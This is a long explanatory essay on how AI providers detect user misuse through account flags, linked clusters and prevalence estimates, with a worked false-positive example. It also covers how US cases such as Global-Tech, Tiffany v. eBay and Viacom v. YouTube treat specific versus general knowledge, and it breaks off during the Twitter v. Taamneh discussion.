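# Account-level and aggregate signs of misuse: what AI providers must know before they must act

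## Individual accounts, statistical patterns and legal standards of knowledge

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run large AI models on their own computers and give people access through accounts. Customers use a chat window or connect other software to the model through a programming interface (an API). Most want help with ordinary work, but a few want help with fraud, hacking or violence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.

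Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider is well placed to notice misuse. An account-level signal is evidence that someone has used a particular account for misuse. An aggregate signal is evidence of misuse that appears only across many accounts or conversations, as a rate or a pattern. A provider can have plenty of one and very little of the other, and people disagree about what each should oblige the provider to do.

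### What a provider can see

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, drew up an early inventory of the records available to a company that rents out AI models. The typical product was then face recognition or translation, but the inventory also applies to chatbots. It includes each request's metadata (the time, the sender's internet address, the account credentials and the size of the input), the input itself, the model's output, any intermediate data, and anything the provider computes afterwards, such as a profile of a customer's normal use. Some of these records exist even if no one is looking for misuse, because a company that charges by the request has to count requests. Payment also leaves a card number, which may reappear under another name.

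The provider does not see what a user does with an answer after copying it out of the chat window. When a business builds its own app on an API, the provider may see a single account that thousands of people use.

No staff could read all this material, so software screens it first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories, such as threats of violence), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users and outsiders also submit reports, and staff may review flagged content. Some systems score a customer's conduct over time as well as single messages. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the Azure OpenAI service weighs how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts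 to break the model's safeguards suggest intent.

All of these give grounds for suspicion, and Javadi and colleagues claimed no more than that for usage patterns. A burst of face-detection requests could come from a state monitoring a crowd or from a wedding photographer sorting a backlog of photos.

### Flagged accounts, linked clusters and prevalence estimates

The most concrete evidence a provider can have is a flagged account. Something in the account's chats, files or behaviour tripped a detector or prompted a complaint, and the provider can examine the record. Flags vary greatly in how strong they are as evidence. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Hash-matching, which ties an account to a file that somebody has already identified, produced 12,614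 of them. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images missing from the lists of identified files, so its hits are guesses about new material, though often good ones.

A linked cluster is a group of accounts that appear, from shared behaviour, payment details or infrastructure, to have the same operator. Suppose two hundred accounts open on the same afternoon, pay with three cards between them and send near-identical prompts around the clock. Any one of them might look ordinary. The evidence of misuse is in the pattern across accounts, which makes it an aggregate signal, but it also identifies specific accounts. A provider can misread it in two ways. The whole group may be harmless, such as a university class or an office behind one internet address, or the group may be criminal but a particular account may only resemble its members.

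A prevalence estimate indicates how common misuse is without identifying the users responsible. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, produces such estimates every day for content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system draws a random sample of posts, weighted towards those that many people saw and that a risk model scores highly. A language model labels each post against the written policy, and the system reweights the results to reflect everything users viewed that day. Pinterest can therefore estimate the rate without examining most of the posts it covers. The rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on complaints would estimate it poorly.

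OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave a figure of the same form, estimating that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the first percentage comes to 1.2 million people a week. This is a signal of risk rather than misuse, since it measures how many people may be in danger. Like any prevalence estimate, it conveys the size of a problem but cannot be used to find any of the people affected. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have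 a large effect when events are this rare.

Ban totals do not measure how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. This does not show that misuse grew eightfold, because any ban total depends on how hard a company looks for violations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also says the company bans accounts for signing up from a country it does not serve and for breaching its terms of service. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about a tenth of the appeals and under 0.4% of the bans. These figures do not show how many bans were mistakes, because they leave out people who wrongly lost an account and went to a competitor instead of appealing.

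### A worked example

A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 (0.1%) misuse it. The provider runs a detector that catches 95% of the misusing accounts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing accounts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
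| All accounts | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the service, is 9,500 divided by 109,400, or about 8.7%. Roughly eleven of every twelve flagged users did nothing wrong. Innocent accounts outnumber misusing ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the misusing accounts. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote to its October 2025 figures: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does, but the rate has to be very low. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% still makes about half of all positives false.

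Yet the same 109,400 flags are enough to work out how much misuse there is, provided that the provider knows its detector's error rates. Write *θ* for the true share of misusing accounts, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. The share of all accounts that the detector flags, *q*, consists of hits plus false alarms:

*q* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

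Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. In the example *q* is 109,400 out of 10 million, or 0.01094, so *θ* = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1% of accounts. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the random error in this estimate when the test's error rates are known. With these numbers it yields a 95% interval of about 0.093% to 0.107%, or 9,300 to 10,700 accounts. The provider can therefore be nearly sure that about 10,000 accounts are misusing its service, even though the odds are about ten to one that any given flagged user is innocent.

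The formula's weak point is its assumption that the error rates are known. If the false positive rate were 1.1% and the provider believed it was 1%, the formula would return 0.21%, about double the truth. If it were 0.9%, the formula would return a negative number. Providers have to estimate these rates from accounts whose status they have checked by hand, and they need to check a great many. With 10,000 accounts known to be innocent, uncertainty about *f* alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the rate the provider is trying to measure. Reducing that error to a tenth of the true rate would take more than a million such accounts. Edwards and colleagues have the same problem in their example, a survey of HIV among pregnant women. Their corrected estimate is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the data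 for checking the test included only 32 people known to be uninfected.

A provider could estimate the number of misused accounts without reviewing every flagged one. If reviewers opened 1,000 flagged accounts at random and found, say, 87 real misusers, they could estimate precision at between 7% and 10%. If the provider also knew its recall, it could estimate the total at roughly 8,000 to 12,000 accounts. The reviewers would also have identified 87 people. Reviewing all 109,400 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 18,000 hours and expose the chats of 99,900 innocent users to staff.

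Repeated signals improve precision faster. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 9,025 misusers and 999 innocent users would be flagged by both, and precision would rise to 90%. This is a good reason to score recurring conduct, as Microsoft does. In practice, though, detectors tend to make the same mistakes. A crime novelist or a security researcher will set off most of them for the same reason.

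*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sets out a version of a puzzle from the philosophy of law. A bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. Courts will accept that testimony. Suppose instead that nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in town. Courts are reluctant to rely on that figure, even though the probability is the same. One explanation is that only the testimony is what philosophers call sensitive. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have given a different answer, but the company's market share would still have been 70%.

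A prevalence estimate resembles the market share because it would be 0.1% whether or not a given user was innocent. Punishing people based on it would also give them no reason to behave. A flag is more like the witness, because the detector would very probably not have flagged an innocent account. A flag is therefore the right type of evidence, but it implies only an 8.7% probability of misuse. That is far too weak to rely on alone, and being more certain of the overall rate does not make it stronger.

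### Specific, generalized and constructive knowledge

Lawyers distinguish between specific and generalized knowledge. Specific knowledge is knowledge of particular wrongful acts or of the particular users who commit them. A copyright notice supplies specific knowledge if it identifies a subscriber's connection and the song that someone shared over it. *Cox v. Sony*, a dispute over an internet provider's duty to cut off repeat infringers, involved such notices. Generalized knowledge is knowledge that some users commit wrongs, without knowing which users or which acts. The provider in the worked example has unusually exact generalized knowledge, accurate to within a thousand accounts. It is harder to say whether the provider also has specific knowledge, because its list includes 9,500 correctly identified accounts but it cannot tell which ones they are.

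Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable provider in the same position would have known, whether or not this one did. If every competitor runs a misuse detector, a court applying this standard might treat a provider that runs none as though it had seen the results. In the worked example, those results would be a rate and a long list of mostly innocent people. The standard therefore does not settle whether the provider's knowledge was specific or generalized.

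Javadi and colleagues noted in 2020 that AI providers could have a reason to avoid finding out about misuse. European law at the time protected hosting services from liability for illegal material as long as they had no actual knowledge of it, and required them to remove it promptly once they did. It was unclear whether AI services qualified for this protection, but a provider that hoped to might prefer to "play dumb". If a provider believes that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it, however, courts treat this wilful blindness as knowledge.

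The leading American statement of the test comes from a case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech Appliances, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's design. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha sold the copies to an American company that undercut SEB.

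In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their acts infringe, and that wilful blindness satisfies this requirement. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must personally believe that the fact in question is very probably true (it is not enough that a reasonable person would have believed it) and must deliberately act to avoid finding out. Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha had not told its own lawyer that it had copied SEB's deep fryer, and this weighed heavily against it. The Court could imagine no motive for the silence except to be able to claim plausible deniability later.

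The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk as enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Wilful blindness requires more than recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have. Even so, the ruling was the first in which the Court allowed proof of wilful blindness to substitute for actual knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011).

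Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that how blameworthy it is may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. That concern has some force for AI companies, which may decline to store or read chats to protect their users' privacy. Kennedy also observed that the law often lets a probabilistic judgement count as knowledge. If so, courts could infer knowledge from facts like Pentalpha's without a separate doctrine of wilful blindness.

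The provider with 109,400 flags can be all but certain that some accounts are misusing its service. But the decision to close an account depends on whether that particular account is misusing it, and the probability of that is 8.7%, so the first part of the *Global-Tech* test fails for every account on the list. The second part is doubtful too, because leaving the list unread looks more like indifference than active avoidance. The answer changes if the provider combines signals until it puts an account at 90% and a manager then tells reviewers not to open it. It may also change if the provider switches off a detector because it was finding too much. Because *Global-Tech* concerned a single patent and a single fryer, it offers little help on whether a firm belief about a whole population of users could ever be enough.

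### What knowledge might trigger

Investigation is the mildest response a provider can make to a signal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. A precision of 8.7% may be high enough to justify this kind of review, which takes staff time and means some loss of privacy for people who did nothing wrong.

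Restricting an account requires more evidence. Restrictions range from a warning or a blocked answer to a permanent ban, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". Shah and colleagues suggest that a provider could also limit the access of users who often trigger its monitors. In the worked example, a provider that banned users after a single flag would shut out 99,900 innocent users to stop 9,500 misusers. OpenAI may also close a user's other accounts when it finds a bannable offence, so a mistake about one account can lead it to close several wrongly.

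A provider can also change the product without identifying any users. Alongside its estimate of suicidal planning, OpenAI described how it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that responses falling short of its standard in conversations about suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65%. A prevalence estimate is enough evidence for such a change, and arguably better evidence than any number of individual flags. But the change burdens all users. A new refusal aimed at 10,000 misusers also applies to the other 9.99 million users whenever they ask something similar.

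Reporting a user to the authorities is the most serious step. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This threshold came under scrutiny over the Tumbler Ridge account, whose user later carried out a mass shooting in Canada. Failing to report a dangerous user and reporting a harmless one can both have terrible consequences. A mistaken report is also harder to correct than a mistaken ban, because OpenAI can restore an account on appeal but cannot undo a police visit.

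These four actions differ in whom they hurt when the provider is wrong, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the provider needs to know who the misusers are. Yet people making legal arguments often assume that a company either knows or does not know, and that everything else follows from that. The question for the court rulings, the reporting laws and the companies' own practice is whether each action needs its own standard of knowledge.

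## Known infringement rates in Tiffany v. eBay and Viacom v. YouTube

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) and *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), rights holders tried to hold the websites responsible for counterfeit jewellery sold on eBay and unauthorised video uploaded to YouTube. They relied partly on estimates of how common the infringement was, which were hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the worked example. The evidence suggested that both companies knew their sites carried a great deal of infringing material, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this general knowledge did not oblige the companies to remove anything.

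### Tiffany's test purchases

In May 2003 the jeweller Tiffany complained to eBay that eBay sellers were offering large amounts of fake Tiffany silver. Tiffany sued eBay a year later. eBay carried about 100 million listings at a time and earned fees from listings and sales, but it never handled the goods. Tiffany's main claim was contributory infringement, liability for helping or encouraging another person's infringement.

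Tiffany bought samples on eBay to estimate how much of the jewellery sold there under its name was counterfeit. Judge Sullivan (2008), who tried *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc* without a jury, described how paralegals searched eBay for words such as "Tiffany" and "sterling" and used a random number generator to choose what to buy. Tiffany's quality inspectors examined 186 pieces bought in 2004 and found 136 (73.1%) to be counterfeit and only 5% genuine. They had suspicions about the rest but did not classify them as counterfeit. In a second round of 139 purchases in 2005, the counterfeit share was 75.5%.

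Sullivan gave these figures little weight. Tiffany's own survey expert admitted that not every item had a known chance of selection, so nobody could calculate a margin of error. The surveys used the same search terms Tiffany's staff used to look for fakes, which probably raised the rate. Tiffany also stopped reporting suspicious listings during the surveys, so its buyers found fakes that eBay would normally have taken down. But even eBay's expert conceded that 30% or more of the Tiffany jewellery on the site was counterfeit, and Sullivan accepted that a significant portion was.

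Tiffany also knew from the survey who had sold it the fakes, which was better evidence than a percentage. Sullivan found no evidence that Tiffany gave eBay those sellers' names before it sued, although it did send eBay the 73% figure.

### Notices and repeat sellers

eBay already had a way to receive specific complaints. A trademark owner could file a notice stating a good-faith belief that a listing infringed its rights, and eBay would take the listing down within 24 hours. Tiffany reported 284,149 listings between 2003 and September 2007, and Sullivan found that eBay never refused to remove one. eBay also ran a "fraud engine", software with more than 13,000 search rules, which looked for about 90 keywords connected with Tiffany among many other things. It could catch a seller who wrote "faux tiffany" in a listing, but it could not tell whether a piece described as genuine really was.

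eBay was slower to suspend sellers. It usually waited for a third violation, although it would act on the first if someone seemed to have joined only to sell fakes. Tiffany wanted sellers suspended after a single notice. Sullivan thought eBay's caution was reasonable because a notice recorded only what Tiffany believed, and Tiffany had sometimes been wrong and asked eBay to restore a listing. A suspension could also cost a seller a livelihood. One notice was therefore enough for eBay to remove a listing, while closing an account took stronger evidence.

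Tiffany proved 23 instances of a reported seller returning to eBay under the same user name, and said it had identified another 178 people who had returned under different names. Sullivan called this a small percentage of the 284,149 reported listings. That comparison understates the problem, because one seller could post hundreds of listings and Tiffany could count only the returning sellers it recognised. Still, Tiffany offered no better estimate of how often suspended sellers returned.

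### The five-item rule

Tiffany's main unmet demand was that eBay bar anyone from listing five or more pieces of Tiffany jewellery. Unlike the surveys, this rule would have singled out particular sellers, because Tiffany inferred from the quantity on offer that the goods were fake. It had some reason to, since a seller would have had trouble getting a large batch from Tiffany. Since 2000 the company had sold new jewellery in the United States only through its own shops, catalogues, website and corporate sales department. It did not discount or sell off surplus stock, and its shops generally refused to sell one customer more than five of the same new item.

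Evidence at trial weakened the case for the rule. Tiffany had applied it at various times to all its jewellery, to new silver only, and to lots of five identical silver pieces. Its chief executive, Michael Kowalski, described it as a "shorthand solution". The limit in Tiffany's shops was meant to curb the resale of genuine jewellery. By 2005 it had risen to 25 items, and staff did not enforce it consistently. Corporate customers could buy in bulk, and at least one eBay seller had sold dozens of authentic pieces. Sullivan could also imagine dealers buying unwanted gifts, because Tiffany gave only store credit for returns without a receipt.

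No one had tested the five-or-more rule either. The surveys did not look for lots of that size, so Tiffany could say what share of its purchases were fake but not what share of those lots were. eBay would have needed the second figure, the rule's precision, to judge how many honest sellers a ban would catch. A few genuine lots show that the rule would sometimes be wrong, but not how often. If 95% of such lots had been counterfeit, eBay would have had a strong reason to inspect them before they went on sale, and perhaps a reason to ban them.

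Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, a data-mining expert who testified for Tiffany, proposed a more elaborate method, an algorithm that would give sellers a "suspiciousness score". He conceded that it could not identify counterfeits and that counterfeiters would learn to evade it. Some of its criteria, including the five-item rule, came from Tiffany, so a high score partly reflected Tiffany's existing suspicions. He also agreed that Tiffany could have run the algorithm itself and reported the results.

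By late 2006 eBay had begun to delay listings for certain brands by 6 to 12 hours so that someone could review them, and it could automatically count the items in a listing. These measures used brand and quantity as reasons to check a listing, which requires much less certainty than a ban. Tiffany argued that eBay should have adopted them sooner. Sullivan found that eBay could have introduced some of them individually as early as 2004, but could not feasibly have made them all work together.

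### Knowledge of particular listings

The legal test came from *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a Supreme Court case about generic drugs. It makes a company liable if it continues to supply "one whom it knows or has reason to know" to be infringing a trademark. Tiffany argued that its letters, surveys and notices, and buyers' complaints, gave eBay reason to know it had a substantial counterfeiting problem, and that eBay was liable if it then failed to act.

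Both courts rejected this reading. In *Tiffany Inc. v. eBay, Inc*, Judge Sack (2010) held for the appeal court that a service must know, or have reason to know, which particular listings are infringing or will infringe. He pointed to the word "one" in the *Inwood* test and to a later Supreme Court case about Sony's video recorders, in which the justices took *Inwood* to be about "identified individuals". This support is fairly weak, and Sack acknowledged that the remark in the Sony case was not binding and that earlier decisions had left the law ill-defined. He also agreed with Sullivan that the five-item rule had no factual basis, so it could not give eBay the required knowledge.

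Sullivan had found an older case with similar facts. In the 1940s Coca-Cola told a rival, Snow Crest, that its investigators had found bartenders in 82 bars using Snow Crest's cola when customers ordered rum and Coke, but it did not name the bars. The court held that this was not enough to show that Snow Crest should have known bars were using its product to infringe. Snow Crest could have warned all its customers, but it could not have cut off the 82 bars without cutting off others too.

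The requirement of specific knowledge would have protected eBay even if Tiffany's 73% had been accurate for the whole site. A listing picked at random would then probably have been counterfeit, and "more probable than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. So the judges were considering more than the probability that a given listing was fake. This is the Blue Bus Company puzzle again, because an honest seller's listing would have carried the same 73% probability as a counterfeiter's.

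Honest sellers were central to Sullivan's reasoning. Trademark law does not let a brand owner stop people from reselling genuine goods, and Tiffany had once asked eBay to ban all Tiffany silver jewellery. If a general accusation were enough to create a duty, a brand could use it to shut down a lawful second-hand market that competed with its own shops.

Sack wrote that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not avoid learning about the particular transactions by looking the other way. eBay was not wilfully blind, because it had acted on the information it received. In a footnote, he added that a company may be liable if it learns that there is infringement on its site and ignores it. This is hard to reconcile with the main holding, because eBay also knew there was infringement on its site and was not held liable. One possible explanation is that eBay's efforts to stop infringement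 helped it win, and that a marketplace that had done nothing might have lost on the same statistics.

The rate mattered more to Tiffany's claim that eBay had misled buyers by advertising Tiffany jewellery on its site and through search engines. Sullivan had dismissed this claim partly because eBay did not know which listings were fake. Sack replied that this had little bearing on whether the advertisements implied that all the jewellery was genuine, when eBay knew that much of it was not. He suggested that a disclaimer might be enough, and eBay could have written one without identifying any counterfeiters. The appeal court sent the claim back to Sullivan, who ruled for eBay again later in 2010 because Tiffany had not shown that the advertisements misled buyers.

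### Red-flag knowledge and the copyright safe harbor

Viacom, the media group that owned Paramount Pictures, sued YouTube and its owner Google in 2007. Other rights holders, including English football's Premier League, brought a parallel case. The two suits covered about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008.

According to Judge Cabranes (2012), in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Viacom cited surveys in which YouTube employees estimated that 75–80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. Credit Suisse, which was advising Google, reportedly estimated that more than 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only 10% of this was authorised. If that estimate was right, more than half of YouTube's content was unauthorised premium material.

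The employees' figure is weaker evidence of infringement than it looks because copyrighted material is not necessarily infringing. Someone who films a birthday party, for example, owns the copyright in the video. The figure also counts each viewing as a separate stream, so a popular clip counts many times. The Credit Suisse figure comes closer to an infringement rate because it separates authorised from unauthorised material. Cabranes accepted that the estimates suggested YouTube was conscious that significant quantities of its material were infringing.

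YouTube relied on a safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The safe harbor protects services that meet set conditions from liability for material they store for users. Among other conditions, a service must promptly remove material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. Even without a notice, it must do so if it has "actual knowledge" that the material is infringing, or if it is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which lawyers call red-flag knowledge.

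Cabranes rejected the rights holders' argument that the red-flag test would add nothing to the actual-knowledge test unless it covered general awareness of infringement. He explained that a provider has actual knowledge if it subjectively knows that a specific item infringes. It has red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make it obvious to a reasonable person that a specific item infringes, whether or not the provider drew that conclusion. Suppose an employee watches a full broadcast of a football match on an anonymous user's page and sincerely assumes that the league allowed it. The employee does not have actual knowledge but may well have red-flag knowledge.

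Red-flag knowledge is therefore narrower than constructive knowledge, which covers what a reasonable provider would have found out. To have red-flag knowledge, a provider must already be aware of the revealing facts, and those facts must concern a particular item.

Cabranes's main argument was that a service with either kind of knowledge keeps its protection by promptly removing "the material", which it can do only if it knows which material to remove. A duty triggered by general awareness would have to be vaguer, such as the rights holders' suggestion of taking "commercially reasonable steps", and he found no such duty in the statute. The estimates were therefore insufficient, "standing alone", to show that YouTube knew of particular infringements.

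But the rights holders also had internal YouTube e-mails and a 2006 report by Jawed Karim, one of its founders. In the report, Karim named shows such as *South Park* and *Family Guy* that users could still find on the site, and wrote that YouTube would benefit from removing "blatantly illegal" content before anyone complained. In 2005, when another founder wanted to take down a CNN clip of the space shuttle, Karim replied that they could do so once YouTube was "bigger and better known". Cabranes held that a jury could find from messages like these that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips. He overturned the lower court's judgment for YouTube and sent the case back, partly to establish whether any clips in the e-mails were among those in the lawsuit.

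Cabranes also asked the lower court to consider wilful blindness. Under the statute, a service does not lose the safe harbor because it fails to monitor its site or look for signs of infringement. He read this as ruling out a broad duty to search based on general awareness. But he held that wilful blindness could still count as knowledge of specific infringements, because it is different from merely failing to monitor.

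A service also loses the safe harbor if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the "right and ability to control", even if it does not know of any particular infringing item. Cabranes held that such control requires more than the power to delete material, and gave the example of a company that exerts substantial influence over what its users do.

### The 2013 ruling for YouTube

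The case returned to Judge Louis Stanton of the Southern District of New York, who asked the parties to report, clip by clip, what YouTube had known (*Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, 2013). YouTube listed 63,060 clips and said it had never received adequate notice of them. Viacom conceded that neither side had the evidence for a clip-by-clip assessment, but argued that the lack of evidence should count against YouTube because it was claiming the safe harbor.

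Stanton held that Congress had put the burden of identifying infringing material on copyright owners. He reasoned that if there was too much video for anyone to say what YouTube had known, this showed the wisdom of requiring owners to give notice. As evidence that the system worked, he noted that in 2007 Viacom had sent notices for about 100,000 videos and YouTube had taken them down by the next business day.

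Stanton then considered Karim's report, which named shows but did not say which clips Karim had seen or where they were. The rights holders said more than 450 clips of those shows had been on the site at the time. Stanton held that YouTube had no duty to look through them, and that wilful blindness applied only if the company had blinded itself to specific infringements. Knowing that infringement was prevalent, and even welcoming it, did not forfeit the safe harbor unless YouTube had influenced or participated in it. He found that it had done neither, and gave judgment for YouTube.

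Stanton's ruling leaves less room for wilful blindness than *Tiffany* seemed to. In *Tiffany*, Sack had faulted a company that generally suspects its users of infringing and deliberately avoids learning which ones. Stanton required a company to come close to identifying an item before it could be wilfully blind to it. Karim had apparently watched some of the clips, and his report narrowed the search to a few hundred, but Stanton did not consider that close enough.

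### Whether a rate could justify a search

Cabranes's argument from the remedy is persuasive about removal, because a company that learns 60% of its videos are infringing still doesn't know which ones to delete. But the argument leaves open whether a known rate should oblige a company to search, take a sample or delay new listings, all of which it can do without first knowing which items are illegal. YouTube had no duty to search because Congress had said that the safe harbor did not depend on monitoring. eBay had none because of the wording of *Inwood* and later cases. Both rules come from American copyright and trademark law, and lawmakers could choose differently for other kinds of harm. Sullivan said they could do so for online counterfeiting, and French courts had already ruled against eBay over counterfeits on its site.

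If each of the 450 clips took three minutes to check, one person could have reviewed them all in about 23 hours. That was a small job for a company that Google bought in 2006 for $1.65 billion. Reviewing the whole site would have been hopeless, since by 2010 users were uploading more than 24 hours of video every minute. A rule that required a company to search when its suspicions were narrow and the search took little effort would have covered Karim's report without requiring YouTube to inspect everything.

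The value of a search also depends on whether the searcher would recognise a violation. eBay's staff often could not have told good fakes from genuine silver by looking at listings, because only a physical inspection could settle it. YouTube's staff could recognise an episode of a television show, but they could not always tell who had permission to post it. Even the companies suing YouTube had trouble knowing what was authorised. Two of the clips in their lawsuit had appeared on YouTube's home page. According to YouTube, which the rights holders did not contradict, the makers of one had posted it themselves, and the agent for the comedy group behind the other had asked YouTube to feature it.

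Rights holders objected that a requirement of specific knowledge rewards companies for not looking. In *Tiffany*, a council of fashion designers told the appeal court that brands would have to police websites "24 hours a day, and 365 days a year". Sack answered that judges could not rewrite the law to help one side. He also thought eBay had a strong market incentive to remove fakes, because cheated customers might leave. But he acknowledged in a footnote that eBay also earned fees from undetected counterfeits. The market argument is even weaker for YouTube, since most people who watched an unauthorised clip of *South Park* had no reason to complain.

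The record in the YouTube case supports the objection. According to the rights holders, YouTube stopped regularly monitoring its site for infringement and declined to build a tool that would alert copyright owners to illegal uploads. It had software that could block copies of known works, but used it only for owners who agreed to licensing deals. The Southern District of New York held that YouTube was free to limit its monitoring in this way, whatever its motives. The most damaging evidence against YouTube was that its founders had looked at particular clips and written about them.

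*Tiffany* offers a better defence of the courts' position. Sullivan found that Tiffany had spent about $763,000 on fighting counterfeits in fiscal 2003, less than 0.05% of its net sales, and had the equivalent of fewer than two full-time employees monitoring eBay between 2004 and 2006. Because Tiffany could recognise its own jewellery and eBay could not, it made some sense to expect Tiffany to find the fakes and eBay to remove them. This division of labour depends on an owner who can see the listings and has a reason to report them. It would work poorly for private misuse, which the service may be the only party able to notice.

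*Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a post on the *Columbia Business Law Review*'s website, raises the same objection about AI, arguing that requiring actual knowledge would encourage AI companies to ignore obvious risks of infringement. It also warns that liability without any knowledge requirement would discourage useful technology. The post appeared shortly before the Supreme Court changed the law of contributory copyright infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, but its point about incentives applies to any rule that depends on what a company has found out.

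A company that measures its misuse rate faces this incentive because it usually has to examine individual cases. An employee who checks 1,000 videos and reports that 600 are infringing has seen which ones they are. If the company keeps a list of those videos, it has specific knowledge and must act on it, but if it records only the percentage, it has the kind of estimate that Cabranes found insufficient. Deliberately discarding the list would come close to what Sack said a service may not do, but a company that never ran the survey would have no list to discard.

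## General knowledge of wrongdoing in Twitter v. Taamneh and Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

The rulings for eBay and YouTube depended on the wording of trademark and copyright law. The US Supreme Court applied general principles of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned terrorism, and *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), which concerned gun trafficking. In both cases, the justices unanimously held that a company does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some of its customers are criminals. The same principles can apply to fraud, hacking and violence, so these rulings are relevant to more kinds of AI misuse than the cases about counterfeits and video clips.

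### The elements of aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting is a form of secondary liability, or legal responsibility for a wrong someone else committed. In *Taamneh* the Court started from a three-part test in *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision. The test requires that someone other than the defendant committed a wrongful act that caused an injury, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

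Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and had not planned the killing, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. The court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she helped him profit from. Hamilton did not know about the particular crime, but she knew whom she was helping and had helped him constantly.

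Courts weigh six factors, none decisive by itself, to judge whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and kind of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

### ISIS accounts on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube, under the Antiterrorism Act. The Act lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

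The family alleged that ISIS supporters had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but failed to find and remove many of the accounts. The family also alleged that the companies' recommendation algorithms had shown ISIS videos to the users most likely to be interested. They did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms, or that the gunman had ever used them. They conceded that the companies had tried to remove at least some ISIS accounts and posts after learning of them. The companies' alleged knowledge was therefore mostly general knowledge that some of their more than a billion users supported ISIS.

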